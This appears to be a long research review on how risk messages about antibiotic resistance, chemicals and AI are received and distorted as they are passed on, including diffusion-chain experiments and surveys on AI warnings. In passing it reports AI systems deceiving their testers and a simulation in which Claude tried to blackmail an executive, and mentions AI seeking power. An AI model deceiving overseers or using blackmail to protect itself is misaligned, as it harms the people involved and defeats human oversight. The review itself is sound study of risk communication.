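Wellcome advises communicators to focus on the "here and now", but its survey does little to support this advice. Respondents rated how much each message made them feel that resistance was a priority. The net scores below are the percentage who answered "to a great extent" or "to some extent", minus the percentage who answered "a little" or "not at all".

| Message about resistance | Net score |
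|---|---|
| It threatens vulnerable people | 67 |
| It threatens everyone | 63 |
| It threatens the next generation | 62 |
| Drug-resistant tuberculosis is killing people again | 59 |
| Medicine will return to the "dark ages" | 57 |
| We face an "antibiotic apocalypse" | 56 |
| It kills about 700,000 people a year now | 55 |
| It will kill 10 million people a year by 2050 | 54 |
| It will damage trade and tourism | 36 |

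The messages about present deaths and deaths in 2050 scored almost the same, and the message about the next generation did better than either. These results don't isolate the effect of timing, because the figure for 2050 is about 14 times as large as the figure for today. People may have given less weight to the later deaths, and the larger number may have offset this. They may also have paid little attention to either number. To find out, researchers would have to change the date but not the number of deaths.

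The advice comes mainly from the focus groups. An American participant thought there were at least ten or twenty years before resistance became a huge problem, and a Japanese participant didn't expect to be affected any time soon. Some people in India trusted scientists to solve it in time. These are plausible reasons for putting off action, and people could easily say the same about AI. But participants in a group discussion may not know what would persuade them to act, and 18 groups across seven countries is a small sample.

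The focus groups and the survey also gave different results on alarming language. Focus group members found "apocalypse" and "dark ages" attention-grabbing but exaggerated, and some compared them to clickbait. KFF's *New Wellcome Report Discusses Most Effective Ways To Communicate About Drug-Resistant Infections* cites an article by Dan Metcalfe, Wellcome's head of campaigns, with a headline describing talk of an antibiotic apocalypse as "alarming, not persuasive". Yet in the survey, the "apocalypse" and "dark ages" messages both scored in the upper fifties, slightly higher than plain figures for deaths. Both results can be true, because a dramatic phrase might make a problem seem urgent at first glance but lose credibility once people discuss it.

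Soares could fairly object that this has little bearing on his own warnings. "Antibiotic apocalypse" is a metaphor, and people who called it exaggerated were right that resistance is unlikely to end the world. When he says superintelligence would kill everyone, he means it literally and has an argument for it. People who never read his argument may still react to his claim as others did to the metaphor.

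Hope made a clearer difference. The statement that resistance is one of this generation's greatest problems had a net score of 50, which rose to 60 when Wellcome added that "we can make a difference if we take action now". Focus group members then wanted to know who should do what, and some became complacent when the message left this out, because they assumed somebody was already dealing with the problem. People with mixed beliefs about AI often think the outcome depends on human choices, and this result suggests that mentioning those choices need not weaken a warning, though they would have to say what the choices are.

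### What later tests found

*Framing superbugs* (Metcalfe, Aldalooj and colleagues, 2021) tested Wellcome's advice on 1,934 people recruited online in October 2019. Participants each read one of five texts. Four used different combinations of the recommended language, and the fifth came from United Nations material on resistance. People who read the recommended language were more likely to donate money or sign a petition, and rated the texts as more important.

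Donations and signatures are better evidence than the opinions measured in most message tests. But Wellcome's head of campaigns led the study, so it was not an independent check. The recommended texts also differed from the United Nations text in several ways. They may have done better because they were easier to read or asked for something specific, in which case their success is not evidence about whether to stress present or future harm.

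One of Wellcome's recommendations did badly in a later experiment. Wellcome had suggested calling the problem "drug-resistant infections" and advised against using "antibiotic resistance" alone, partly because people might think that their bodies become resistant. Grailey, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Differing terminology used to describe antimicrobial resistance can influence comprehension*, showed 4,296 people in the United Kingdom one of four posters about the problem. The posters differed only in their title, which was "Antimicrobial Resistance - AMR", "Superbugs", "Antibiotic Resistance" or "The Antibiotic Crisis".

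"Antibiotic Resistance", the name that Wellcome had warned against, did best, ahead of the more dramatic "crisis". People who saw it agreed most often that the problem was serious and important, and scored higher than the "Antimicrobial Resistance" group on three multiple-choice questions about what resistance is, what causes it and how to reduce it. They also remembered the title better. The gains in attitude were small, because agreement was above 80% in every group. Grailey and colleagues did not test Wellcome's favourite, "drug-resistant infections", which might have done just as well.

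Grailey and colleagues also came closer than most researchers to testing comprehension, because their questions had right and wrong answers. But none of the three questions was about timing, so someone could answer them all correctly without knowing whether the worst effects had already happened.

Another of Wellcome's principles is to make people feel personally at risk, and the evidence for this is also mixed. *Testing Different Message Styles about Unnecessary Antibiotics Using an Online Platform* describes studies of how people react when a doctor does not prescribe antibiotics. Explaining the harm to society seemed to have more effect than explaining the harm to the patient, and raised concern about resistance more. The advantage appeared in only one of the main outcomes, so it may not be reliable. If it is, some people will give up a benefit to prevent harm to others, and a warning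 about AI would not always need to show readers how it will harm them personally.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Climate change and antibiotic resistance have already done measurable damage. Wellcome can tell people that about 700,000 die each year from resistant infections and that the number will grow if nobody acts. The later harm is the same kind of harm on a larger scale, so a person who accepts the present figure has a good reason to take the forecast seriously. But an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction has no precedent, and experts disagree about whether or when it might happen.

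This makes the advice to "focus on the here and now" hard to follow. A writer could describe harm that AI does today, such as chatbots hurting young people, but this harm has a different cause from a loss of control over AI systems. Cases in which AI systems deceive their testers are closer to the cause of the later harm, but they have so far done much less damage than the writer fears. She would still have to explain why a minor incident could be an early sign of a catastrophe.

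The "undermining modern medicine" message doesn't transfer easily either. The harm with antibiotics is that they stop working, whereas people who fear losing control of AI expect the danger to come from systems that work extremely well. A writer can still combine the benefits and the danger in one sentence by saying that a catastrophe would deprive humanity of all the good AI might have done. But this doesn't explain why very capable systems would be dangerous, whereas a short account of how bacteria adapt does show patients why antibiotics stop working.

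Deciding whether to give a date is also difficult. The forecast for 2050 extends a problem that doctors already see in hospitals, and it would still be useful if the deaths came ten years late. Someone who names a year for an AI catastrophe has no such record to cite, and people may stop listening to her if the year passes without a catastrophe. If she gives no date, readers will guess one, and those who have just seen AI improve their medical care may assume that the danger is too distant to matter.

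## Experiments in which a balanced message is passed on

Most people will learn secondhand what AI researchers believe, from a news report, a colleague or a relative. So even if a writer's own readers understand her mixed belief, she has to worry about what they will tell others.

Concern about a risk can grow or shrink as word of it spreads, which researchers call the social amplification of risk. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues proposed this idea in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) to explain why the public sometimes reacts strongly to risks that experts consider minor. Their main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They thought the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident led to stricter regulation, reduced the use of reactors worldwide and increased opposition to nuclear power. Concern can also shrink, as with radon gas in homes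 and driving without seat belts, two well-documented hazards in which the public showed little interest.

In this account, everyone who passes on information about a risk is an "amplification station", including scientists, journalists, campaigners, officials and friends. Each takes in only part of what they hear, interprets it and sends on a new message. The filtering can begin with the experts. In 1984, when Americans were worried about chemicals in food and groundwater, the Environmental Protection Agency focused its assessment of the pesticide ethylene dibromide on those two sources. The agency knew that leaded petrol was another significant source, but the public first heard only about food and water.

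Kasperson and colleagues do not treat the experts' estimate as the true risk and the public's reaction as a distortion of it. An accident that kills nobody may still reveal that a company or regulator is doing its job badly, which gives people good reason to worry more. Growing alarm about AI would not by itself show that the public had made a mistake. But if a writer believes that AI offers large benefits and also poses a grave danger, people who hear only about the danger after her message has been passed on many times misunderstand her view.

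The 1988 paper offers a framework but does not test it. Researchers can test one part of it, how word passes from person to person, with a diffusion chain. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett pioneered this method more than 80 years before researchers first used it with risk information. In his experiment, British participants retold a Native American story, which gradually changed to fit their culture.

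### Ten conversations about triclosan

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, were the first to study risk information in this way. They studied messages about triclosan, a widely used antibacterial chemical with disputed side effects. They ran 15 chains in April 2013 and analysed up to ten people in each, though five chains had fewer than ten.

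The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles about triclosan's benefits and harms, which the researchers had taken from the first page of Google results. The second person then came into the room, and the two talked about triclosan for as long as they liked. The first person left, the third came in to talk to the second, and so on to the end of the chain. The researchers recorded and transcribed every conversation.

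They identified 61 units of information, such as a particular side effect in mice, across all the conversations and tracked each unit from one conversation to the next. In the chain they describe in most detail, the first speaker mentioned 30 units. The second passed on 13 of these, and only three reached the end of the chain, all of them distorted. People along the way added seven new units, two of which also reached the end, so the last message contained five.

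Losses were heaviest in the first two retellings. After that, each unit of information had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each step. The researchers found no significant difference in how soon people dropped different kinds of information, such as side effects and personal anecdotes. But they had no category for dates or conditions, so their results can't show whether "in a few decades" or "unless governments act" would disappear sooner than the rest of a message about AI.

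The chains' messages also became less alike as they were passed on, although all the chains had started with the same six articles. At the first position, an average of 53% of the units in one chain's message were missing from another chain's message. At the tenth, the average was 87%. One chain ended up focusing on Greenpeace protests, another on breastfeeding and another on environmental damage.

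This partly supports Arnold's "five words" argument, because most of the detail disappeared. But Arnold hopes that a writer can choose which few words survive, and in these chains different details survived each time. The articles weren't written to make any one point stand out, so a deliberately memorable summary might be more likely to survive.

### Positive statements disappear faster

Moussaïd and colleagues also classified each sentence as positive if it suggested that triclosan was useful or safe, negative if it described or suggested harm, and neutral otherwise. Both positive and negative sentences became rarer along the chain, but the positive ones declined faster. According to the researchers' fitted curves, about 24% of the original number of negative sentences remained at the tenth position, compared with about 11% of the positive ones.

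Suppose a writer's first reader describes AI to a friend in ten sentences about benefits and ten about dangers. At these rates, the tenth person would pass on roughly one sentence about benefits and two or three about dangers. The message would have gone from balanced to about 70% negative, but both sides would have lost most of their sentences.

Speakers also seemed to change the message to fit their own view. The more dangerous they considered triclosan, the more they tended to lose positive statements and keep or add negative ones. The correlation was only 0.25, so a speaker's opinion explained little of how the message changed. The researchers measured that opinion after the conversations, so some people may have become worried because they had just spent several minutes describing harms.

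### How a balanced message can become extreme

The researchers built a simple model of how listeners and speakers affect each other. In it, α⁰ is a person's concern before she hears the message and α is her concern afterwards, both on a scale from 0 (not at all dangerous) to 1 (extremely dangerous). The message has a signal, σ, which is the number of negative statements divided by the number of positive and negative statements together. The influence factor, s, is how far she moves from her own view towards the message, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). Then

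α = α⁰ + s(σ − α⁰)

Participants' average concern at the start was 0.65, and the researchers estimated s at 0.45. If a person with these values hears an evenly balanced message, σ is 0.5, and her new level of concern is

α = 0.65 + 0.45 × (0.5 − 0.65) ≈ 0.58

The message has calmed her slightly, but her concern is still 0.58. In the model, this is also the probability that a statement she adds is negative and that a statement she drops is positive. (The preprint gives these probabilities the wrong way round, so that worried people would add reassuring statements, which would contradict its own simulations.) She is therefore more likely to make the message more alarming than less when she passes it on. The next listener will tend to hear a slightly negative message and pass on an even more negative one.

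The table shows how a person who starts at 0.65 would react to different messages.

| Share of negative statements she hears | Her concern afterwards | Likely change when she passes it on |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.36 | more positive |
| 25% | 0.47 | slightly more positive |
| 50% | 0.58 | slightly more negative |
| 75% | 0.70 | more negative |
| 100% | 0.81 | much more negative, if anything positive were left |

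Her concern reaches the tipping point of 0.5 when about 32% of a message's statements are negative. In a chain of people like her, a writer would need more than two positive statements for every negative one to stop the message from drifting towards alarm. Equal numbers of each would suit only listeners who leaned neither way.

Even those listeners could end up with an extreme message. If everyone starts at 0.5 and the first message is balanced, the first change is equally likely to be positive or negative. If it adds a negative statement, the next listener becomes slightly more concerned and slightly more likely to add another. After 50 retellings in the researchers' simulations, most messages were either strongly positive or strongly negative, although their average was still about 0.5.

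People's opinions move less than the messages do, because each listener starts from her own view. The simulations used an influence factor of 0.5, so even an entirely negative message would move someone from 0.5 only to 0.75. In a group that is already very worried, the message soon matches what everyone already thought and no longer changes anyone's mind. The writer has then failed to inform the group, although its members haven't become more extreme.

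The real conversations support the model only loosely. Hardly any participants had heard of triclosan, so the researchers took their "before" rating from a question about chemicals in food and cosmetics generally. Part of the apparent change may therefore come from the difference between the two questions. The estimate of 0.45 also has a statistical problem, because it comes from comparing how far people moved with how far the message was from their starting point. Both quantities are calculated by subtracting the same initial rating, so they would tend to rise together even if the message had no effect.

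The model also leaves out the loss of detail. Its messages stay about the same length on average, whereas the real ones shrank to a few statements. The balance of a short message can change very quickly. If a message has two positive and two negative statements, and a speaker drops a positive one and adds a negative one, it goes from 50% to 75% negative in a single retelling.

### Starting from an even balance

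The six articles about triclosan were unbalanced. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (Popovic, Bentele and colleagues, 2020) used the same articles in a later experiment and classified 36% of their statements as negative, 9% as positive and the rest as neutral. Moussaïd's chains therefore began with about four negative statements for every positive one, so they may show only what happens to a text that is already alarming.

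In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) assigned 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, to 14 chains. Seven chains were about nuclear energy and seven about food additives, which people dread less. The first person in each chain read about 1,500 words from sources such as the BBC and *National Geographic*, containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements, and then wrote a message for the next person.

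Messages became more negative along the chains, although the original texts were evenly balanced. On average, 74% of the positive and negative statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% of those about food additives.

Jagiello and Hills conclude that messages about dreaded topics become negative more quickly, but it is safer to conclude that messages about nuclear energy were more negative on average than those about food additives. When they analysed the topics separately, the rise in negativity was statistically significant for nuclear energy but not for food additives. However, when they compared the two rates directly, they found no significant difference. The topics also differ in many ways besides dread, and many participants must have heard about nuclear accidents long before the experiment.

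Including equal numbers of positive and negative statements also does little to guarantee balance. In the nuclear texts, one positive statement was that the steam from cooling towers is harmless, while the negative statements described how radioactive fallout from Chernobyl spread over the surrounding area and killed a forest. A reader who remembers Chernobyl and forgets the steam may have kept the more important fact. If a message sets faster medical diagnosis against human extinction, readers will probably remember the extinction and forget the diagnosis, however many sentences each gets.

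### Showing people the original again

Jagiello and Hills tested one remedy, which was to reintroduce the original articles partway through each chain. Each chain split in two after the fifth person. In one branch, the sixth person read the fifth person's message and the original articles. In the other, the sixth person read only the message. Two more people followed in each branch.

Seeing the articles made the sixth person's message more accurate. It distorted 20% of the statements, compared with 61% in the other branch, and contained many more new statements. But it was not clearly less negative, so people who saw the full text seem to have corrected the facts without changing the tone. In the chains about nuclear energy, the sixth message in both branches was still more negative than the first person's.

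This result comes from only seven nuclear chains, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement in tone. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a link to the full article will undo a one-sided summary. Readers who have seen an alarming summary may look for the alarming parts of the article, as Jagiello and Hills suggest their participants did.

People who said they knew more about the topic changed their opinion less and passed on a smaller share of negative statements, although the second result was clear only for food additives. The correlation between the negativity of the message people received and the rise in their concern was 0.54 in the third of participants who knew least and 0.34 in the third who knew most. Participants rated their own knowledge, and the researchers did not assign it at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference. If knowledge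 is the cause, Karnofsky's preference for repeated contact with a smaller audience makes sense, because the next alarming or reassuring message would sway those people less.

### A closer look at the first retelling

Popovic and colleagues looked at a single retelling in more detail. To learn how stress affects people's reactions to risk information, they randomly assigned about half of their participants to a stressful task, which was to give a speech as if applying for a job and then count down in steps of 17 in front of two unsmiling interviewers. The others did a similar but calm task. All participants read the triclosan articles and wrote a message to inform another person.

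The articles raised concern by 23 points on a 100-point scale in the calm group, but only 11 in the stressed group. The model's influence factor was 0.43 for calm people and 0.23 for stressed ones. Stressed people also wrote less negative messages. The researchers suggest that the body's recovery from stress makes people pay less attention to bad news. Yet people who felt more stressed when the researchers asked about triclosan tended to be more concerned about it, whichever task they had done. The stressful task was unrelated to triclosan, and a warning that is itself frightening could have a different effect.

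The calm group's results are more useful for anyone with a mixed belief. Their influence factor is close to the earlier estimate of 0.45 and avoids that estimate's weakness, because Popovic and colleagues asked about triclosan itself both before and after the articles. They also found that people who were more concerned before reading wrote more negative messages afterwards, with a correlation of 0.29. Because the concern came first, this is better evidence than the original chains provided that people bend a message towards the view they already hold.

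Other results from the experiment are evidence against a steady drift towards alarm. In the calm group, the first retelling did not make the message more one-sided. In that group's messages, 43% of statements were negative and 13% were positive. People had mainly left out neutral material. Among the statements that took a side, about 77% were negative, compared with 80% in the articles.

The participants' initial concern was also only about 0.30, compared with 0.65 in the earlier experiment, where participants were asked how dangerous chemicals in general were. In a chain of people who start at 0.30, the model's tipping point would be a message with about 75% negative statements, instead of 32%. The same balanced text would then tend to become more reassuring as people passed it on. Predicting how a message about AI will drift therefore requires a good measure of what people think beforehand,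 and small changes in the survey question could reverse the prediction.

### When reassurance spreads faster

Reassurance can spread faster than warnings, even when it is false. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments* reports a game in which a disaster might strike and players could send their neighbours a "safe" or "danger" signal. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, even when a disaster was coming and one player knew it.

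A follow-up, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, found that experience changed which messages spread. When a disaster was coming, false reassurance spread further than true warnings in the first round, but warnings spread further in later rounds. People facing a catastrophe that can happen only once would have no later rounds to learn from.

These players had to decide whether they were in danger, while participants in the triclosan chains only had to talk about an unfamiliar chemical. People with nothing at stake may repeat a disturbing fact because it makes the conversation more interesting, but people who would have to act on a warning may prefer to hear, and say, that everything is fine. Both situations could arise with AI, for instance when friends discuss the news and when employees decide whether to report a problem.

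### How far an expert's judgment travels

A writer may hope that people will repeat her message more carefully if she is an expert. *Reach and speed of judgment propagation in the laboratory* (Moussaïd, Herzog and colleagues, 2017) studied this under favourable conditions. In 20 chains of six people, each person had to say in which direction a group of dots was moving among other dots that moved at random. The first person had an easy version of the task and was usually right. The others had a hard version, but could see the previous person's answer and change their own.

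After each of the 15 rounds, everyone learned the right answer, so they could judge how reliable the previous person was. The first person's judgment influenced the second person after about two rounds, the third after four and the fourth after about eight. It rarely influenced the fifth or sixth.

The researchers used a model to work out why. Small copying errors alone would have let the influence travel through about ten people. Participants also gave about twice as much weight to the previous person's errors as to their own, and together these effects cut the distance to three or four people. An expert on AI risk faces worse conditions because nobody shows her listeners the right answer after each conversation. But people can also read her directly or hear the same judgment from several experts, which was not possible in these chains.

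None of these researchers compared chains that began with a full message to chains that began with a one-line verdict, or asked the last person in a chain what the original author thought. Much of the detail disappeared in their experiments, so it is plausible that both kinds of chain would end with similar messages. But a few facts did survive, and a fact such as "it could cure diseases" might be enough to stop the last listener from concluding that the author sees no benefit in AI.

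### Retelling a story and sharing a link

People on social media often pass on a text by pressing a button, without having to remember, rephrase or even understand it. The text does not change, so the main question is which texts people choose to share.

*From Storytelling to Facebook* (Acerbi, 2022) compared retelling a story with choosing to share it, using the same short stories for both. Acerbi wrote a negative, a threatening and a disgusting story, and paired each with a neutral version that differed in one detail. In the first experiment, 1,080 people in the United Kingdom retold the stories in chains of three. In the second, 1,200 others said whether they would share them, either anonymously on a large site such as Reddit or with friends.

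Negative content had an advantage in both experiments. More of the negative story survived retelling than of its neutral version, and more people said they would share it, both anonymously and with friends. The threatening story also survived retelling better than its neutral version, but people were not clearly more willing to share it. Disgusting content had no advantage in either experiment. Acerbi suggests that content may matter more when people have to remember and retell a story than when they only have to share it.

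If Acerbi is right, the drift in the laboratory chains may exaggerate what happens when people forward articles about AI. But each kind of content was represented by a single story, so the result for threats could be due to something peculiar to that story. Participants also only said what they would do, and the negative story was paired with a neutral version, never a positive one. Acerbi cites research in which emotional content spread well online whether it was positive or negative. Enthusiastic claims about AI might therefore spread as well as alarming ones, and careful mixtures of the two might spread less well than either.

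In all, people chose to share 27% of the stories anonymously and 18% with friends. Most texts people read therefore go no further, at least by this route. A writer who wants people to share her article intact has to make it attractive enough, and an obvious way is to put a strong verdict in the headline. People who then see only the headline will get a verdict even though no one has retold the article.

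Sharing also depends on who is connected to whom. In Moussaïd's simulations, messages became extreme most easily among people who already agreed with each other. Cheng and Jin (2025), in *Echo Chambers and Homophily in the Diffusion of Risk Information*, looked for such groups in 388,722 reposts about the risks of genetically modified organisms on Weibo, a Chinese social media site. Users tended to repost from people who shared their attitude, and opponents of the technology did so more than others. But users also often reposted from people with different attitudes.

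Some contact across groups may not be enough to keep a message accurate. In a mathematical model by the Stanford economist Jackson and his co-authors, a tiny share of people who always relay their preferred message, whatever they have heard, can typically prevent others from learning the truth from relayed messages. Limiting how many contacts each person can forward a message to partly restores learning in the model, and some messaging platforms have begun to set such limits. Writers cannot set these limits, but they can publish the same mixed message in several places, so that fewer people depend on a long chain to hear it.

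## Experiments with messages about AI

Most of the experiments so far used messages about other subjects, such as vaccines, antibiotics and triclosan, but researchers have begun to test texts and talks about AI. Some tested how much a single warning can change people's opinion of AI, and others tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI does today.

### A packet of warnings

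Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages about AI to read and asked for their views before and after. They recruited people online between January and May 2026, excluded anyone who had studied computer science or AI, and analysed 815 responses. They mainly studied wording, but also gave 97 of these people a "Doomsday" packet to check that reading could change opinions at all in one session. They expected a warning to change opinions partly because Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) had reported that framing affects Americans' support for AI development.

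The Doomsday packet contained excerpts from three published pieces. One was the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks, which explained how an AI system's goals might drift and how it might seek power. Another was a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. The third was Anthropic's account of simulations in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive over an affair.

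The table shows how readers' average answers changed. The first three rows use five-point scales. In the next three, readers ranked who was to blame when AI use led to harm, from 1 (most responsible) to 3 (least). The remaining rows show the change in the percentage who agreed, excluding those who were unsure.

| Question | Change after reading | Evidence of a change |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on society is positive | −0.40 | very strong |
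| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | very strong |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | unclear |
| Rank of the user | +0.02 | points to no change |
| Rank of the developer | +0.05 | points to no change |
| Rank of the AI system | −0.07 | unclear |
| AI will be as good as doctors in 10–20 years | −4 points | unclear |
| I would prefer an AI doctor | −6 points | unclear |
| AI will be as good as teachers in 10–20 years | +4 points | unclear |
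| I would prefer AI teachers for children | −4 points | unclear |
| AI will put human experts out of work | +9 points | unclear |
| AI can replace human company | −3 points | unclear |

Among people who read a warning about AI, opinions of AI's effect on society fell by a tenth of the scale's width. The warning's real effect may have been slightly larger, because opinions rose by 0.05 to 0.13 points among people who read neutral explanations of AI instead. The change in opinion therefore differed by about half a point between readers of the two kinds of text.

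Readers of the Doomsday packet expressed less worry about loss of control afterwards, even though the packet had warned them about it, probably because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after. The first question was whether humans might come to rely too much on AI, which is easy to accept, and the second was whether humans might become unable to turn AI systems off. Agreement fell in every group, by 0.29 to 0.75 among readers of the neutral packets but by only 0.14 among readers of the warnings. The warnings therefore probably did raise concern about losing control, at least compared with the packets about recommendation systems, where the gap was widest. A test of change within the Doomsday group alone cannot detect this effect.

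It is harder to tell whether the warnings also made AI seem less useful, as the affect heuristic would predict. The question about AI's overall effect combines benefits and risks in a single answer, so a person's answer can become more negative even if her view of the benefits stays the same. If she keeps her benefit rating at 9 but raises her risk rating from 5 to 8, the difference between the two falls from 4 to 1.

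The question about doctors comes closest to measuring a benefit. The share of people who expected AI to match human doctors fell from 35% to 31%, which could easily be chance. Only 82 people gave a definite answer, so the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 4. A fall would fit the affect heuristic, while a rise would fit Karnofsky's worry that people hear "dangerous" as "powerful". The result gives neither explanation much support, and the group was too small to rule either out.

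Readers' lower confidence in testing is closer to what Karnofsky wants, because he thinks people should know that a system may look safer in tests than it is. But general pessimism about AI could have produced the same answers. One of the later questions was whether testing could prevent false statements, which has little to do with catastrophe.

### Making AI sound human

Hou and colleagues used the other four packets to test whether people think differently about AI when writers describe it in human terms. Two were about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two were about the systems that recommend films and products. Each packet had two versions, one saying that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

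The wording made almost no difference. Opinions of AI's effect on society rose by 0.13 after either version of the text about language models. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect of wording with how well they fit no effect. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other.

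This result is surprising for people who blame words like "thinks" for hype or fear. In their review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that descriptions of AI systems influence how people understand them and what roles people let them take. The result and their view could both be right, since years of hearing that chatbots "think" may affect people in ways that reading eight pages does not.

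Hou and colleagues suggest that readers respond more to a text's substance than to its style, but their comparison does not quite establish this. The Doomsday packet differed from the others in both its facts and its alarming tone, and the researchers never varied tone separately. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a calm account of the same dangers would have lowered people's opinion of AI as much.

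### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harm?

Some critics object to talk of existential risk because they think it draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public discusses extreme risks, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had the same worry, including one who thought stories about superintelligence are popular partly because they are easy to tell.

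In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether hearing about extinction makes people less concerned about problems such as biased software. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people. DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities, reports that the participants came from the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or stressed its benefits.

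Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harm. Participants were much more worried about present harm to begin with. In a University of Zurich news release, Gilardi concludes that public debate should not be "either-or" and that people need to understand both kinds of problem.

The catastrophe headlines changed people's views even though present harm worried them more. Warnings about extinction may therefore still have an effect, even though extinction ranked low in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues.

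These results are encouraging for someone who wants to warn about both present harms and future catastrophe, but they are weaker evidence about messages that mix risks with benefits. A reader who judges AI by one overall feeling, as the affect heuristic describes, would become more worried about both dangers after a warning about either, so the heuristic gives no reason to expect one danger to distract from the other. The same reader might also decide that AI is less useful.

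The distraction argument is also mostly about institutions. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out as a formal argument whose first premise lists four effects of talk about existential risk:

- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves;
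- it lets companies steer public discussion towards the future;
- it leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

Warnings about an AI takeover could distract legislators, editors and funders from present harms without making the public care less about those harms. For example, a parliament could spend all its time for AI legislation on preventing a takeover while voters remain as worried about biased software as ever. Experiments with headlines can't detect this kind of distraction, because they measure only what readers think. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far when it cites Hoes and Gilardi as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

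Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the institutional version. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. They also note that academics, politicians and campaigners signed the best-known public statement on extinction risk along with company executives. These are reasonable objections, though one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Settling the matter would require tracking how legislators and funders divide their time and money as talk of existential risk rises and falls.

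### Good and bad news about robots

In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) directly compared good news with bad news about collaborative robots, or cobots, which share tasks and space with factory workers. They recruited 1,151 people in Germany to match the working population in age and gender, and gave each person one of six short mock newspaper articles.

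Three articles were positive and three were negative, with one of each on safety, on jobs and on workers' autonomy. The positive article on safety said that cobots could reduce severe injuries by 30%, and the negative one said they could increase them by 30%. Afterwards everyone rated cobots in general. The table shows the ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Average rating of cobots | After good news | After bad news |
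|---|---|---|
| Safety | 61.4 | 55.8 |
| Benefits | 64.8 | 62.8 |
| Overall value | 60.0 | 56.8 |

(The preprint labels the first row "perceived risks", but the answers to the individual questions show that higher numbers mean greater safety.)

Readers found the positive articles far more positive and reassuring than the negative ones, yet their opinions of cobots differed by only 2 to 6 points. Safety ratings differed by about 0.3 times the typical spread of people's answers, and benefit ratings by only about 0.1 times. There was no neutral article, so the positive articles may have raised the ratings, the negative ones may have lowered them, or both.

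The affect heuristic would predict the small difference in benefits, because the benefit questions were about efficiency and workload, and an article about job losses gives no reason to think robots are inefficient. But some articles were relevant to those questions. For example, the negative article about safety said that robots could increase physical strain. The spill-over from risk to benefit may therefore be even smaller than the table suggests.

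Brauner and colleagues were more interested in whether a slanted article changes how people combine safety and benefits into an overall verdict. They fitted an equation to each group's answers. With all ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, the equation for people who read bad news is

value = −0.091 + 0.687 × safety + 0.630 × benefits − 0.324 × safety × benefits

and the equation for people who read good news is

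value = −0.009 + 0.518 × safety + 0.445 × benefits + 0.006 × safety × benefits

They conclude that safety and benefits both matter more to people after bad news, and that risk then becomes a "dealbreaker" that even large benefits cannot offset. If so, a warning about AI could stop people from giving its benefits much weight.

The equations don't support this conclusion. In the first one, 0.630 is the weight of benefits only for someone who rates safety at zero. For someone with the average safety rating of 0.558, the weight is 0.630 − 0.324 × 0.558, or about 0.45, the same as in the good-news group. The weight of safety, calculated the same way, is about 0.48 after bad news and 0.52 after good news. On average, then, the slant of the article hardly changed how much either rating counted.

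The "dealbreaker" seems to come from the mislabelled safety rating. The last term of the first equation lowers the weight of benefits as perceived safety rises, from about 0.57 at a safety rating of 0.2 to about 0.37 at 0.8. Benefits therefore had more influence on the verdicts of people who thought cobots dangerous. Brauner and colleagues read the term as if it referred to risk, but the average ratings in the table fit the equations only if the variable is safety.

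This pattern is uncertain, because the difference between the two groups was only moderately significant and the equations describe how ratings vary between people but don't show what causes a verdict. Still, these data are no reason to fear that bad news makes people ignore benefits. The bad news mainly affected how safe people thought cobots were.

### An hour of argument

A talk gives a speaker more time than a headline or short article, and lets the audience object. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an event at Harvard in March 2026 where Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, asking, for example, whether language models might understand human values better than older kinds of AI because they learn from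 human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same questions before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because people chose between seven brackets, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median could only move from the middle of one bracket to the middle of another. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same bracket both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

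How much people had already heard about the subject made a large difference. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
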